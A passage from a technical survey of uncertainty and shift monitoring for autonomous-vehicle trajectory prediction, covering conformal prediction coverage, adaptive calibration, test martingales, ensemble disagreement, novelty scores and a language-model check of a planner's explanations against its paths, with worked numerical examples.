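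Absolute predictive checks, such as a threshold on the normalised squared residual, address the objection more directly because they test each model separately. In the BIBeR example, an error of six standard deviations gives a $d^2$ of 36. If the forecast were right, an error that large would occur about once in 65 million observations, so the check would reject both forecasts even though the posterior assigned nearly all its probability to one. Galceran and colleagues' anomaly test serves this purpose for driving policies.

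These checks share the weaknesses of other surprise scores, and rejecting a model doesn't supply a better forecast. Designers can combine the two approaches by using the posterior to adjust the forecast while at least one model passes the check, and switching to a fallback when none does.

Another option is to rely less on the model's exact probabilities. Bansal and colleagues' own method uses the belief only to rule out actions below a minimum probability. The robot then allows for every path made of the remaining actions, however improbable the path as a whole. Walking straight ahead was never an unlikely step, so the space between the two goals stayed in the reachable set, and the robot went around the person. The method would still fail if the person took an action that the model gave a very low probability at a single step, such as turning back. Lowering the minimum would cover that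 case too, but the reachable set would then approach the worst case, causing unnecessary braking.

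## Exchangeability and forecasts with guaranteed coverage

The size of the reachable sets in the Bayesian tests depended heavily on hand-tuned settings. Conformal prediction instead sets the size of a region from recorded errors, as Chakraborty and colleagues did when they enlarged their basic set. It guarantees coverage, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the predicted region. The guarantee holds for any predictor, even a poor one, and for any distribution of errors, if the errors are exchangeable.

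### Frames from one drive and whole drives

Errors $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$,

$$(e_1,\dots,e_n)\;\overset{d}{=}\;(e_{\sigma(1)},\dots,e_{\sigma(n)})$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable errors need not be independent. If the same badly fitted camera recorded every drive in a batch, its fault affects the errors on all of them, but the order of the drives carries no information.

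Exchangeability is stricter than stationarity because it requires every pair of errors to have the same joint distribution, however far apart they are. In a single drive, an error closely resembles the one a tenth of a second earlier and hardly resembles one from ten minutes before. Swapping the errors from the second and six-thousandth frames would break that pattern, so the errors aren't exchangeable even in ordinary traffic.

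Whole drives are a better calibration unit than single frames. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, score each drive by its worst planning moment. Only the drives have to be exchangeable, and moments within a drive can depend on each other in any way. Exchangeability is plausible for a random sample of drives from one fleet, area and season. It fails if the calibration drives were in summer and the new one is in winter, or if a software update has since changed the predictor. Scoring whole drives also requires far more driving, because an hour-long drive with 36,000 frames yields only one score.

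*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) takes one random frame from each pedestrian's track. The resulting guarantee applies to one random frame of a new track, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole track.

### The 90th of 99 errors

Split conformal prediction holds some recordings out of training and uses them for calibration. Suppose there are 99 calibration drives, and the designers measure the error of one position forecast, made three seconds ahead, in each drive. They sort the errors and find that the 90th smallest is 4 metres. They then draw a circle with a 4-metre radius around each new forecast.

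The reasoning, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set out, takes two steps. If the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore falls inside the circle with a probability of exactly 90%. For $n$ calibration errors and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the radius is the error with rank

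$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

A bad predictor doesn't invalidate this guarantee. It only makes the circle larger.

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the new drive and the set of 99 calibration drives. A real vehicle would use one calibration set for months, and its true coverage would depend on that set. Across calibration sets, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about 6% of sets give coverage below 85%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, which holds for the set in use with a stated confidence. In the example, choosing the 94th error instead of the 90th would give coverage of at least 90% with a confidence of about 94%.

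The average is also taken over all kinds of situation, so coverage is not guaranteed at the junction ahead. If 90% of forecasts concern straight roads, where the circle covers 98% of outcomes, and the rest concern junctions, where it covers 18%, the overall coverage is exactly 90%. Calibrating on junctions alone would correct the average coverage at junctions, but that average would still mix quiet junctions with busy ones, and no calibration set exists for the exact combination of junction, driver and weather that the car faces.

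Choosing when to act causes a similar problem. Chang and Ahmed's guarantee limits the share of all paths that are certified as having enough clearance but turn out to have too little. If the limit is 10% and the system certifies only 20% of paths, half of the certified paths could have too little clearance without breaking the guarantee.

A planner also needs coverage at every step of a path. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) divides the allowed miss rate by the number of steps. For 90% coverage over 20 steps, each step may miss only 0.5% of the time, which requires at least 199 calibration paths. With only 99 paths, the required rank is 100, which exceeds the number of paths, so the region is unbounded.

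### Adjusting the region after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès dropped the assumption of exchangeability and adjusted the allowed miss rate as outcomes arrive. If $a_t$ is the current level, $\alpha$ the target and $g$ the step size, the rule is

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+g\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each covered outcome raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore takes the level from 0.1 to 0.055, and nine covered steps restore it. The table follows three misses in a row, with the same 99 calibration errors.

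| Misses in a row | Level | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90th error |
| 1 | 0.055 | 95th error |
| 2 | 0.010 | 99th error, the largest |
| 3 | −0.035 | Unbounded |

An unbounded region always contains the outcome, so the level then rises again. It takes nine steps to return to 0.010, where the radius is finite. At ten outcomes a second, the planner would have no usable forecast for almost a second.

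Over $T$ outcomes, the actual miss rate is guaranteed to stay close to the target:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(a_1,1-a_1)+g}{gT}$$

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. In the example, the bound is $19/T$, so the miss rate is within one percentage point of 10% after 1,900 outcomes, or just over three minutes.

A left turn lasts 3.5 seconds and produces 35 outcomes. If the level starts at 0.1, the rule permits six misses in that time, and one could be enough to cause a collision. The rule permits more misses after quiet traffic. If 80 outcomes in a row fall inside the region, the level rises to 0.5 and the radius shrinks to the median calibration error. It then takes 11 consecutive misses to make the region unbounded, and the rule permits 14 misses during the turn. A long run without misses slows the response,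 as it does for a Bayesian filter without forgetting.

Gibbs and Candès describe choosing the step size as a trade-off between adapting quickly and keeping the regions stable. The step size they used on stock-market data, 0.005, would lengthen the three minutes to half an hour.

Other methods are designed to preserve the guarantee for each forecast, but they require more information about the shift. Gibbs and Candès review a method that reweights the calibration errors by how common each input is on the road relative to the calibration data. It handles changes in how often inputs occur, but not changes in how road users behave given those inputs. *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops a robust method for motion planning, whose prediction regions extend the guarantee to shifted environments. The basic idea of robust coverage is that if no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage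 points, a region with 95% coverage before the shift still has at least 90% afterwards. However, the user has to supply that 5-point limit, and an unforeseen shift may exceed it.

Coverage varies widely in tests on recorded traffic. On motorway data, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that coverage closely matched its 95% target after calibration. *CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, AAAI 2025) reported much lower coverage on Argoverse 1, which contains city driving from Miami and Pittsburgh. With a 90% target, split conformal prediction covered 40% of outcomes for the predictor LaneGCN. The CUQDS method, which updates the radius after every forecast, covered 75% for LaneGCN and between 72% and 83% across four predictors.

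Updating clearly helped, but oddly, LaneGCN's uncalibrated intervals gave 50% coverage, better than split conformal prediction, even though the calibration and test drives came from the same dataset. The calibration errors must have been unusually small, perhaps because of how the researchers trained the predictor or divided the data. Huang and colleagues also adjust the radius according to the average miss rate so far, which differs from Gibbs and Candès's rule. Over the 39,472 test sequences, the original rule with a step size of 0.005 would have guaranteed coverage within half a percentage point of 90%, though possibly by using some unbounded regions.

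### Betting against exchangeability

A monitor can also test whether the errors are exchangeable. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) explains the method, a conformal test martingale, as the capital of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The capital starts at 1. The bets are fair, so if the errors are exchangeable the capital stays the same on average and is unlikely ever to grow large. For capital $M_t$, Ville's inequality gives

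$$P\left(M_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha\ \text{for some }t\right)\le\alpha$$

Exchangeable errors therefore take the capital to 100 with a probability of at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

Each bet uses a p-value, which is roughly the share of errors so far that are at least as large as the newest one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives a classical betting rule that multiplies the capital by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, this factor is $1/(2\sqrt p)$. Suppose the capital is 8 and the newest error is the fourth largest of 100, so $p=0.04$. The factor is 2.5 and the capital rises to 20. If the error were the 64th largest, $p$ would be 0.64, the factor would be 0.625 and the capital would fall to 5. Six p-values of 0.04 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 244, well above the alarm threshold.

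CUSUM guarantees a mean time to false alarm, not a limit on the probability of ever raising one. If that mean is one hour, every vehicle will eventually raise a false alarm, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would average about 1,000 an hour. With a martingale and a threshold of 100, on average no more than 10 of the 1,000 vehicles would ever raise a false alarm.

This guarantee makes the test slow to respond to late changes. In ordinary driving, the rule above lowers the logarithm of the capital by an average of 0.19 per error, or 116 over a minute. If every error then ranked in the top tenth, each would raise the logarithm by about 0.96, and the capital would need about 12 seconds to recover its losses before it could rise towards 100. Bets that adapt to past results lose less, but *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that one such test's median delay still grew about ninefold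 when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary samples.

Resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1 would remove this delay, but it would also turn the test into a form of CUSUM. The threshold of 100 would then guarantee only an average of at least 100 steps, or ten seconds, between false alarms.

Shifted errors also enter the pool that later errors are ranked against. After 1,000 ordinary errors and 1,000 much larger ones, the next large error can have any p-value up to about 0.5, so it hardly looks unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this by ranking every error against a fixed historical sample. The ranks are then no longer independent, so each bet has to account for the earlier ranks.

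The most serious difficulty for a vehicle is that errors within a drive are not exchangeable to begin with. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that a monitor's scores can inherit dependence from the forecast errors, and that overlapping forecasts can amplify it. A martingale may then reach 100 on an ordinary drive, correctly rejecting exchangeability but raising a useless alarm. With one score per drive, the test could still detect a change across a fleet over days or weeks.

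Another solution is to bet against the forecast. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests a model's own predictions at each step without assuming that the true process is exchangeable or stationary. In the left turn, the predictor gives 85% to holding speed, 12% to braking and 3% to accelerating. A gambler who assigns these outcomes 60%, 10% and 30% multiplies the capital by 0.71 if the car holds speed, 0.83 if it brakes and 10 if it accelerates. If the forecast is right, the average factor is 1. Two accelerating cars in a row take the capital from 1 to 100. However, the test needs accurate probabilities, because over a long enough time even a slightly wrong predictor could trigger it.

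### Tests with a planner in the loop

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used adaptive regions to steer a simulated drone away from a thrown frisbee. They updated the region for *k* steps ahead using the error of the forecast made *k* steps earlier. They ran 1,000 simulations for each allowed miss rate. The results below are for a rate of 2.5%, with distances apparently in metres.

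| Method | Runs in which the planner found a path | Frisbee avoided in those runs | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.9 |
| Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.3 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their drone avoided the frisbee without keeping an excessive distance. But its planner found no valid path in 16% of runs, because the regions sometimes grew suddenly, and the paper suggests adding a backup controller for such cases. The Kalman filter, which assumes Gaussian errors, arguably did best. The formal guarantee holds only on average over time, requires the planner to find a path at every step, and covers only the next step, a twentieth of a second ahead.

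Contreras and colleagues used calibration to decide when a planner should stop relying on its forecast. Ten small neural networks each predict a pedestrian's path, and a score measures how much their predictions differ. While the score stays below a threshold calibrated for about 4% false alarms, the planner uses the average forecast. When the score exceeds the threshold, the planner instead avoids the pedestrian's reachable set, calculated from an assumed maximum speed.

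In their simulated crossing, the pedestrian either walked normally or, after 1.3 seconds, ran straight at the car. Each planner had 20 simulations. The switching planner never hit the pedestrian and got past in 60% of the normal cases. A planner with fixed conformal regions got past equally often in the normal cases, but it hit pedestrians who ran at the car because its regions were calibrated on normal walking. A planner that always used the reachable set avoided every collision but never reached its goal. The attack was extreme and 20 runs are few, but this is the clearest demonstration that calibrated regions alone don't protect against a shift.

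The detector flagged 4.4% of normal cases, close to the target, and 91.3% of abnormal ones. When Contreras and colleagues applied it to Trajectron++ on nuScenes, they flagged a whole track if any frame's score exceeded the threshold. The detector caught 211 of 230 altered tracks but flagged 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary ones. The 4% limit applied to single frames, and any of a track's many frames could trigger a false alarm. Conformal calibration does not guarantee a detection rate, which depends on how well the score separates normal cases from abnormal ones.

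A cautious vehicle can also change the behaviour of the road users it was calibrated on. Strawn and colleagues added conformal regions to a learned controller and cut its collisions in simulation by 80%, but their method assumes that the robot doesn't affect how others move. Binny and Dixit (2025) drop that assumption in *Who Moved My Distribution?*. Their method alternates between recalibrating and replanning, and they derive conditions under which it converges.

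Chang and Ahmed (2026) tested the PDM-Closed planner in closed-loop simulation on 50 nuPlan scenarios. They added a step that replaced the planner's chosen path when that path's predicted clearance was negative and a better candidate existed. The planner kept its original choice in 93.2% of 5,409 decisions. The average closest distance rose from 1.22 to 1.24 metres, which could easily be chance, and the overall driving score fell from 0.944 to 0.940. This version of the step had no conformal correction, and Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for it.

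### Regions too wide to drive through

A forecast region can meet its coverage guarantee and still be useless to a planner. A region that contains the whole city has 100% coverage, and using that region nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time gives exactly 90%. Real regions can be nearly as uninformative. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated forecasts on 1,000 nuScenes tracks. The radius grew from about 1 metre at half a second to about 27 metres at six seconds, a circle as wide as 15 traffic lanes. A planner that had to avoid this circle around every car would often be unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

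Much of that width comes from the predictor, which assumed constant speed and heading. A better predictor would make smaller errors, so the circles would be smaller. A circle also extends equally in every direction, although a car's position is much harder to predict along its lane than across it.

Chang and Ahmed calibrate the clearance of the chosen path, which avoids wasting space on errors that don't matter. They subtract a correction from the clearance the planner expects, calibrating it on 150 recorded drives and testing the result on another 150. With a single forecast and a coverage target of 90%, the correction was 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of paths still had a clearance of at least zero after it. When they averaged the clearance over the worst 10% of predicted futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3%. Actual coverage was 93.3% with the single forecast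 and 96.7% with the average.

This is good evidence that a guarantee need not be too conservative to be useful, at least over the four-second horizon tested. But each drive contributed only one planning moment, so the experiment didn't show how large the correction would be for the worst moment of a long drive. Calibrating each city separately, with only 50 drives per city, also gave single-forecast corrections that varied from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore.

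When following another car, a vehicle that replans many times a second can keep correcting its speed, so it mainly needs a tight region for the next moment. But a left turn commits the vehicle for 3.5 seconds, so the width of the region later in the forecast matters too. Replanning also increases the chance that at least one region misses the true outcome. If ten successive regions each have 90% coverage and their misses are independent, all ten contain the true outcome only 35% of the time.

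## Novelty and disagreement as warnings before the outcome

In the left turn, a monitor that relies on outcomes can raise an alarm only after the vehicle has started to cross. Novelty, which measures how much an input differs from the training data, can provide a warning while the vehicle is still waiting and before anyone has moved unexpectedly. But novelty is an imperfect sign of prediction error, because a predictor may forecast an unfamiliar scene well or a familiar one badly.

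| | Good forecast | Bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | A car keeps its lane on a dry motorway | An ordinary oncoming car speeds up during the left turn |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | A carnival float follows the road at walking pace | A tow truck pulls a pickup backwards and at an angle |

A perfect novelty monitor would raise an alarm for the float and the pickup but miss the oncoming car, which looks like any other until it accelerates. Hodge and colleagues also describe gaps in learning, where the training data cover a situation but the network has not learned it. Those situations would probably get a low novelty score too.

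Novelty and error are only loosely linked in recorded traffic. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) tested a predictor on Shifts, a dataset whose training data excludes some cities and all rain and snow. The predictor's average error was 1.03 metres on ordinary test scenes and 1.23 metres on shifted ones. A perfect novelty detector that removed every shifted scene would have lowered the overall average by only 4%, from 1.07 to 1.03 metres.

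### Disagreement between separately trained networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks should make similar forecasts where training examples are plentiful, but they may extrapolate differently where examples are too scarce to determine the answer. A monitor can run all of them on the same input and measure how far their forecasts differ.

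Some of the spread in the combined forecast has nothing to do with novelty, because road users are unpredictable even in well-known places. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, separate the two using entropy. If $q_m$ is the forecast of network $m$ and there are $M$ networks,

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac1M\sum_m q_m\Big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(q_m)}_{\text{inherent unpredictability}}+\;\text{disagreement}$$

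Researchers call the inherent part aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce only the disagreement. The table shows three invented cases with two networks and a car at a T-junction.

| Forecasts | Total | Inherent | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: left 50%, right 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One: left 99%. The other: right 99% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
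| Both: left 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first two cases the combined forecast is 50% each way, so a planner that receives only that forecast can't tell an ordinary junction from one the networks have not learned. In the last case the disagreement is zero, and it stays zero if the car then turns right.

Real forecasts are continuous, so Distelzweig and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each network's predicted end positions and estimated the entropies from random samples. They simulated perception faults by deleting part of a car's track or part of the lane map. In the examples they show, disagreement was a useful sign of the deletion.

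*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses a simpler split for forecasts with a single Gaussian. It treats the average of the networks' variances as the inherent part and the variance of their mean positions as the disagreement. Distelzweig and colleagues consider variance less suitable when a road user has several distinct options. For example, one network might forecast that a car will go straight on while another gives left and right 50% each. Both mean positions lie straight ahead, so the variance of the means is zero, even though the forecasts share no outcome. The entropy method gives a disagreement of 0.69.

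### Robust imitative planning

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) applies disagreement directly to a planner. Its method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several networks on recordings of expert driving. Each network estimates the probability that an expert would follow a given path. The numbers below are invented log-probabilities for three candidate paths.

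| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6.0 | −9 |
| B | −8 | −2 | −9 | −6.3 | −9 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 | −4 |

A planner would choose path A if it used only network 1 and path B if it used only network 2. One version of RIP chooses the path with the best average score, and another chooses the path whose worst score is best. Here both choose path C. The variance of a path's scores also serves as a warning, and it is 12.7 for path A and 0.2 for path C.

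Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of scenes they built in the CARLA simulator. The planners learned from CARLA's autopilot in one town, then drove in places with features that town lacked, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that aren't right angles. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without a traffic violation or accident.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
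|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74 | 47 | 70 | 20 |
| RIP, best average | 84 | 65 | 98 | 38 |
| RIP, best worst case | 87 | 63 | 88 | 42 |

RIP beat the single network everywhere, but even its better version failed on most roundabout trips, completing 21 of 50 compared with the single network's 10. Another planner, Learning by Cheating, had solved an earlier CARLA challenge almost perfectly but completed only 8% of these trips, so its good results on familiar kinds of road had given little indication of how it would perform on roundabouts.

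Filos and colleagues also recorded the variance four seconds before each of 50 crashes and found it a useful warning. They describe collecting only scenes that ended in a crash, so their result doesn't establish how often the variance would be high on an uneventful drive.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold. The vehicle follows the expert's path, and AdaRIP adds that path to the training data and updates its networks. Success rates in the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was again CARLA's autopilot, which can respond instantly, whereas a person may need several seconds to understand the scene. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and that these updates can make the networks forget what they learned earlier.

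### Density in the predictor's internal features

Methods that need only one network have since overtaken ensembles as detectors on recorded traffic. Wiederer and colleagues use the predictor's encoder, the part that converts a scene into a list of numbers, called features, before the rest of the network turns them into a forecast. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the predictor as usual, then freeze it.
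2. Run the training scenes through the encoder and store 128 features for each road user.
3. Fit a mixture of six Gaussians to the stored features.
4. On the road, score each new set of features $h$ by $-\ln q(h)$, where $q$ is the density of the fitted mixture.

A high score means that few training scenes produced similar features. Calculating the score and a separate estimate of the forecast error added 5% to the running time, whereas running five networks instead of one added 400%.

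On Shifts, the density score had an AUROC of 0.57. Two ensembles of five networks scored 0.52 and 0.51, no better than single networks of the same types. The comparison may be unfair to RIP, because the ensembles' score averaged the networks' confidence instead of measuring the variance between them. Even 0.57 is close to chance. One likely reason is that the predictor receives tracks and a lane map, not camera images, so snow can change its features only if it makes people drive differently or makes the tracks noisier.

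The density score was also poor at identifying bad forecasts. Wiederer and colleagues ranked the forecasts by score, discarded the highest-scoring ones first and measured how quickly the remaining error fell. The density score achieved 28% of the possible improvement over a random order. A small network trained to estimate the forecast error from the same features achieved 88%, but its AUROC for detecting shifted scenes was only 0.52. Wiederer and colleagues therefore recommend using both the density score and the network.

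Guo and Su raise a broader concern about detectors that judge one frame at a time. These detectors work well for image classification, but in trajectory prediction each frame's error may be small while the errors accumulate as road users interact.

### Gradients from forecasting the past

*Forecasting the Past* (April 2026) also used Shifts, reaching an AUROC of 0.71 by forecasting positions already observed. The method splits the last five seconds of a car's track into two halves and stretches each to the length the networks expect. The frozen encoder processes the first half, and a new decoder, trained on ordinary tracks, forecasts the second. The score is the size of the loss gradient.

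The main score here measures how much the values entering the decoder's last layer would have to change to fit the observation better, whereas other gradient methods measure the change needed in the network's weights. This choice matters because the gradient for all the weights had an AUROC of only 0.59, and the loss itself had 0.51.

A simplified case suggests why the gradient can work when the loss does not. For a Gaussian forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ and error $e$, the loss is $e^2/2\sigma^2+\ln\sigma$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the forecast position has size $e/\sigma^2$. Suppose one forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, another has a standard deviation of 2 metres, and each is wrong by one standard deviation. The less certain forecast has the larger loss (1.19 against −0.19, leaving out the constant) but the smaller gradient (0.5 against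 2). The loss is therefore high in any scene that is hard to forecast, while the gradient gives more weight to errors in confident forecasts.

The method depends on something odd having happened in the last few seconds, so it isn't purely a test of novelty. In the left turn, it would give no warning about an oncoming driver who has held a steady speed so far.

Results on a second dataset, Argoverse, are less reassuring. The researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and tested whether the monitor could detect them. The AUROCs were 0.70, 0.71 and 0.79, but the removed manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than ordinary driving, which the paper attributes to unstable training. If an AUROC of 0.70 depends on reversing the score, it would be 0.30 in a vehicle that treats high scores as warnings.

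The researchers also monitored a planner in the Highway simulator, a simplified driving environment. They trained the monitor on 10,000 episodes without collisions, then tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. For the collision episodes, they used the monitor's score from one second before impact.

| AUROC | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.958 |
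| Isolation forest | 0.991 | 0.679 | 0.911 |
| Autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.643 | 0.851 |

An isolation forest scores how easily random splits separate an input from the rest of the data. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary inputs, so its reconstruction error tends to be higher on inputs that differ from them.

These figures are much higher than those on Shifts, but the "out-of-distribution" class consists of collisions, so the test measures how well the score predicts an imminent crash, not how well it detects a new city or an unusual vehicle. One second before impact, the cars' movements may already make the danger obvious. One second is also barely enough warning, because a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time and needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

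### End-to-end planners

An end-to-end planner may not expose a forecast, but several monitors use its internal features, its planned path, or both. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports that RiskMonitor predicts collisions from a planner's internal features, REDOUBT combines shift detection in those features with the uncertainty of the output, and Argus checks planned paths for hazards and intervenes.

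Advani and colleagues tested whether a planner's internal features help predict its failures. They monitored VAD, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes and counted a failure whenever its planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the path the human driver took. A classifier trained on 512 internal features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.868. Another classifier reached 0.924 using 24 numbers that described the vehicle's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Adding the internal features to those 24 numbers did not clearly improve prediction.

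Because the failure is defined by the planned path, a monitor that receives the path could have an unfair advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that can't be read directly from the 24 numbers, such as passing too close to another road user or touching the road boundary. The internal features still added no clear benefit. A stronger objection is that nuScenes may be a special case. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a planner can perform competitively on it using only the vehicle's own motion. A fast vehicle will also miss by 2 metres more easily than a slow one.

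They also tested a network that draws lane maps from camera images. A density score on its internal features predicted poor maps with an AUROC of 0.73, a classifier trained on the same features reached 0.77, and a classifier that used only the finished map reached 0.83. So novelty helps predict failure, but labelled failures and the network's own output help more. However, a trained classifier learns from failures the developers have already collected, so it may not recognise a new kind.

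### Checking a planner's explanation against its path

A vision-language-action planner that explains itself gives a monitor another comparison to make. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the planned path carries out the manoeuvre in the explanation:

1. The planner, Alpamayo 1.5, outputs an explanation and a path for the next 6.4 seconds.
2. The monitor finds the lane on the map that best fits the path and calculates the path's distance from the lane centre at each point.
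3. A language model reads the explanation and these measurements and scores their agreement from 1 to 5.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is 1 or 2.

The lane measurements matter because roads bend. In one case the explanation was "nudge left", but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's initial heading. The lane curved right, and the vehicle had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Without the lane measurements, the language model flagged this correct path as a mismatch.

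Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on the 100 explanations that people had judged reliable. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of mismatches it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.82, compared with 0.38 for fixed rules without a language model.

Speed is a problem because the planner produces ten paths a second. A small language model running locally took about 30 seconds per check. A model that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning, took about 0.1 seconds, but its F1 score was 0.65. Yu and colleagues ran all the tests on recorded outputs, so no alarm changed how the vehicle drove.

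A path can agree with its explanation and still be unsafe. Both come from the same network, so if it wrongly detects a slow vehicle ahead, the explanation and the path may both reflect that error. Two of the nine unsafe paths in the main test agreed with their explanations, as did five of 15 in a separate set from hazardous scenes. Agreement also doesn't show that the explanation caused the path. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which changing the explanation altered the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION, another planner of this type.

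The monitor also depends on the explanation describing the scene correctly, which people had to verify in this test. It compares text with a path and does not check whether the scene is unusual. A language model could also be used to look for unusual events, such as a pickup moving backwards, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate would need separate tests.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran a novelty monitor based on how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera images. Its better version flagged three of the nine unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones, while the explanation monitor flagged seven and 18. In the hazardous scenes, one version of the novelty monitor flagged one of the 15 unsafe paths and another flagged two. The counts are small and the novelty monitor was simple, but the results are consistent with unsafe plans often coming from scenes that look ordinary.

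### Whether uncertainty rises under shift

Many of these methods assume that networks become less certain, or disagree more, when an input is unfamiliar. Some tests support this assumption. The variance in RIP gave useful warning before crashes, and the ensemble that Contreras and colleagues used on nuScenes detected most of the altered tracks.

A predictor's own uncertainty can fail to detect unfamiliar scenes. When Wiederer and colleagues used it as a novelty score, its AUROC was 0.503, about the same as chance, although the average error was 20% higher in the shifted scenes. The same uncertainty ranked forecasts by error well, achieving 84% of the possible improvement over a random order. It apparently measured how hard a scene was to forecast, whether or not the scene was familiar.

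Confident failure also occurred in CARNOVEL. Filos and colleagues found that the probability that the single network assigned to its plan gave no usable warning four seconds before its crashes.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together once in 100,000 cases. But if half of each network's errors come from the same gap in their training data, all five are wrong together in at least 5% of cases. If they also make the same wrong forecast in those cases, checking for disagreement will miss half of each network's errors.

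None of the studies here counts how often every member makes the same mistake. RIP's worst-case rule rejects a path if any network finds it sufficiently improbable, yet it still failed on 58% of the roundabout trips, which is consistent with shared errors. Some of those failures may have had other causes, such as every available path scoring badly.

Designers can make an ensemble's members more varied. Filos and colleagues trained each network on a different random sample of the recordings, and the method of Distelzweig and colleagues allows different types of network in one ensemble. But if no recording contains a pickup being towed backwards, neither method adds one, and all the members may wrongly forecast that such a pickup will move in the direction it faces.

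## When a wrong forecast matters and how the vehicle should respond

If a predictor forecasts that a pickup being towed backwards will move in the direction it faces, the forecast is wrong, but the error matters only if the pickup could affect the vehicle's path. A harmful failure is a wrong forecast that makes the planner choose a worse or more dangerous path. The test is to compare the chosen path $\hat\pi$ with the best path for what the other road users actually did, $y$. If $C(\pi,y)$ is the cost of path $\pi$ given $y$, the harm is

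$$\text{harm}=C(\hat\pi,y)-\min_{\pi}C(\pi,y)$$

Suppose the vehicle is about to pass a cyclist, with a forecast gap of 1.5 metres. Passing costs nothing if the gap is at least 1.5 metres, plus 10 for every metre it falls short. Waiting behind the cyclist costs 2 in delay. Another car is driving on the far side of a concrete barrier. (The costs are invented.)

| What happens | Cost of passing | Cost of waiting | Best plan | Harm from passing |
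|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves as forecast | 0 | 2 | Pass | 0 |
| The car behind the barrier is 2 metres off | 0 | 2 | Pass | 0 |
| The cyclist is half a metre closer | 5 | 2 | Wait | 3 |

The error for the car is four times as large as the error for the cyclist, but only the cyclist error changes the best plan. If the cyclist were half a metre further away instead, passing would still be best and the harm would be zero.

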